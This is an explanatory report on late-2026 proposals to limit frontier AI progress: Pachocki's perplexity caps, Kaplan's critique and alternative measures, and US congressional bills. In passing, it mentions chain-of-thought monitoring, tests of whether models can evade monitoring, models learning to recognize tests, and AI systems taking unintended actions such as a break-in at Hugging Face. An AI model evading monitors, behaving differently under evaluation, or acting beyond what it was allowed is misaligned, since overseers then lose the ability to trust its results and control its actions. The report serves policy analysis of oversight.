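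Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to about 2.2. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

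He wants developers to agree on a first limit, which he doesn't specify, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would also agree on ways to test one another's safety claims.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports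 in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

Perplexity doesn't directly measure how far AI exceeds people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, so developers could agree on a perplexity limit and still not know which capabilities it would allow.

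Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose one model treats "sleeping" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "sleep" and "ing" and gives each part 1/2. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a loss of 1.39 per token and the second 0.69. An outside tester could solve this by running both models on the same unpublished text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

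### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. The loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

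He supports this with OpenAI's published losses and the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. A safety limit needs to guarantee that the models it allows are weak, and a high loss can't guarantee that, although a low loss does guarantee a minimum level of ability. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A regulator watching only the loss would have missed most of the progress in that time.

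Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could stay within the limit and give up almost nothing by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on the first stage could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

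Pachocki's proposal allows for part of this criticism, since he asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The rules could require a model to stay within both a loss limit and a capability limit, so that a developer couldn't avoid them both through extra reinforcement learning. Developers could still game the loss, but auditors who can see the training code would be more likely to notice than outsiders who see only the score.

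Faisal reports that Kaplan would add three measures to the loss: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. This combination fits the danger better, but each part has problems. Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models, and METR's estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests, which would make a good result on an evasion test less reassuring. For now, using several imperfect measures together looks safer than relying on any one, because a developer would have to get around all of them.

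### Bills before the US Congress

The companies' proposals all depend on their consent. By 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the AI policy publication Transformer, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals that would not require company consent. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

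Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement would do little about self-improvement if companies could still use unapproved models for their own research.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what GovAI recommends. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check work in progress as well as the finished product. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties, which might include a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Liability doesn't require anyone to measure the pace of progress, though it applies only after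 something has gone wrong.

The dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan over what to measure would complicate a growth limit. An American law also can't directly stop a laboratory in another country. Supporters could reply that evaluators inside the leading American companies would learn which measures work, and that other countries are more likely to accept checks that the United States already applies to itself. Timing is a harder problem, because most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR measured, Anthropic's index would rise by about 44 points in that time, twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3.
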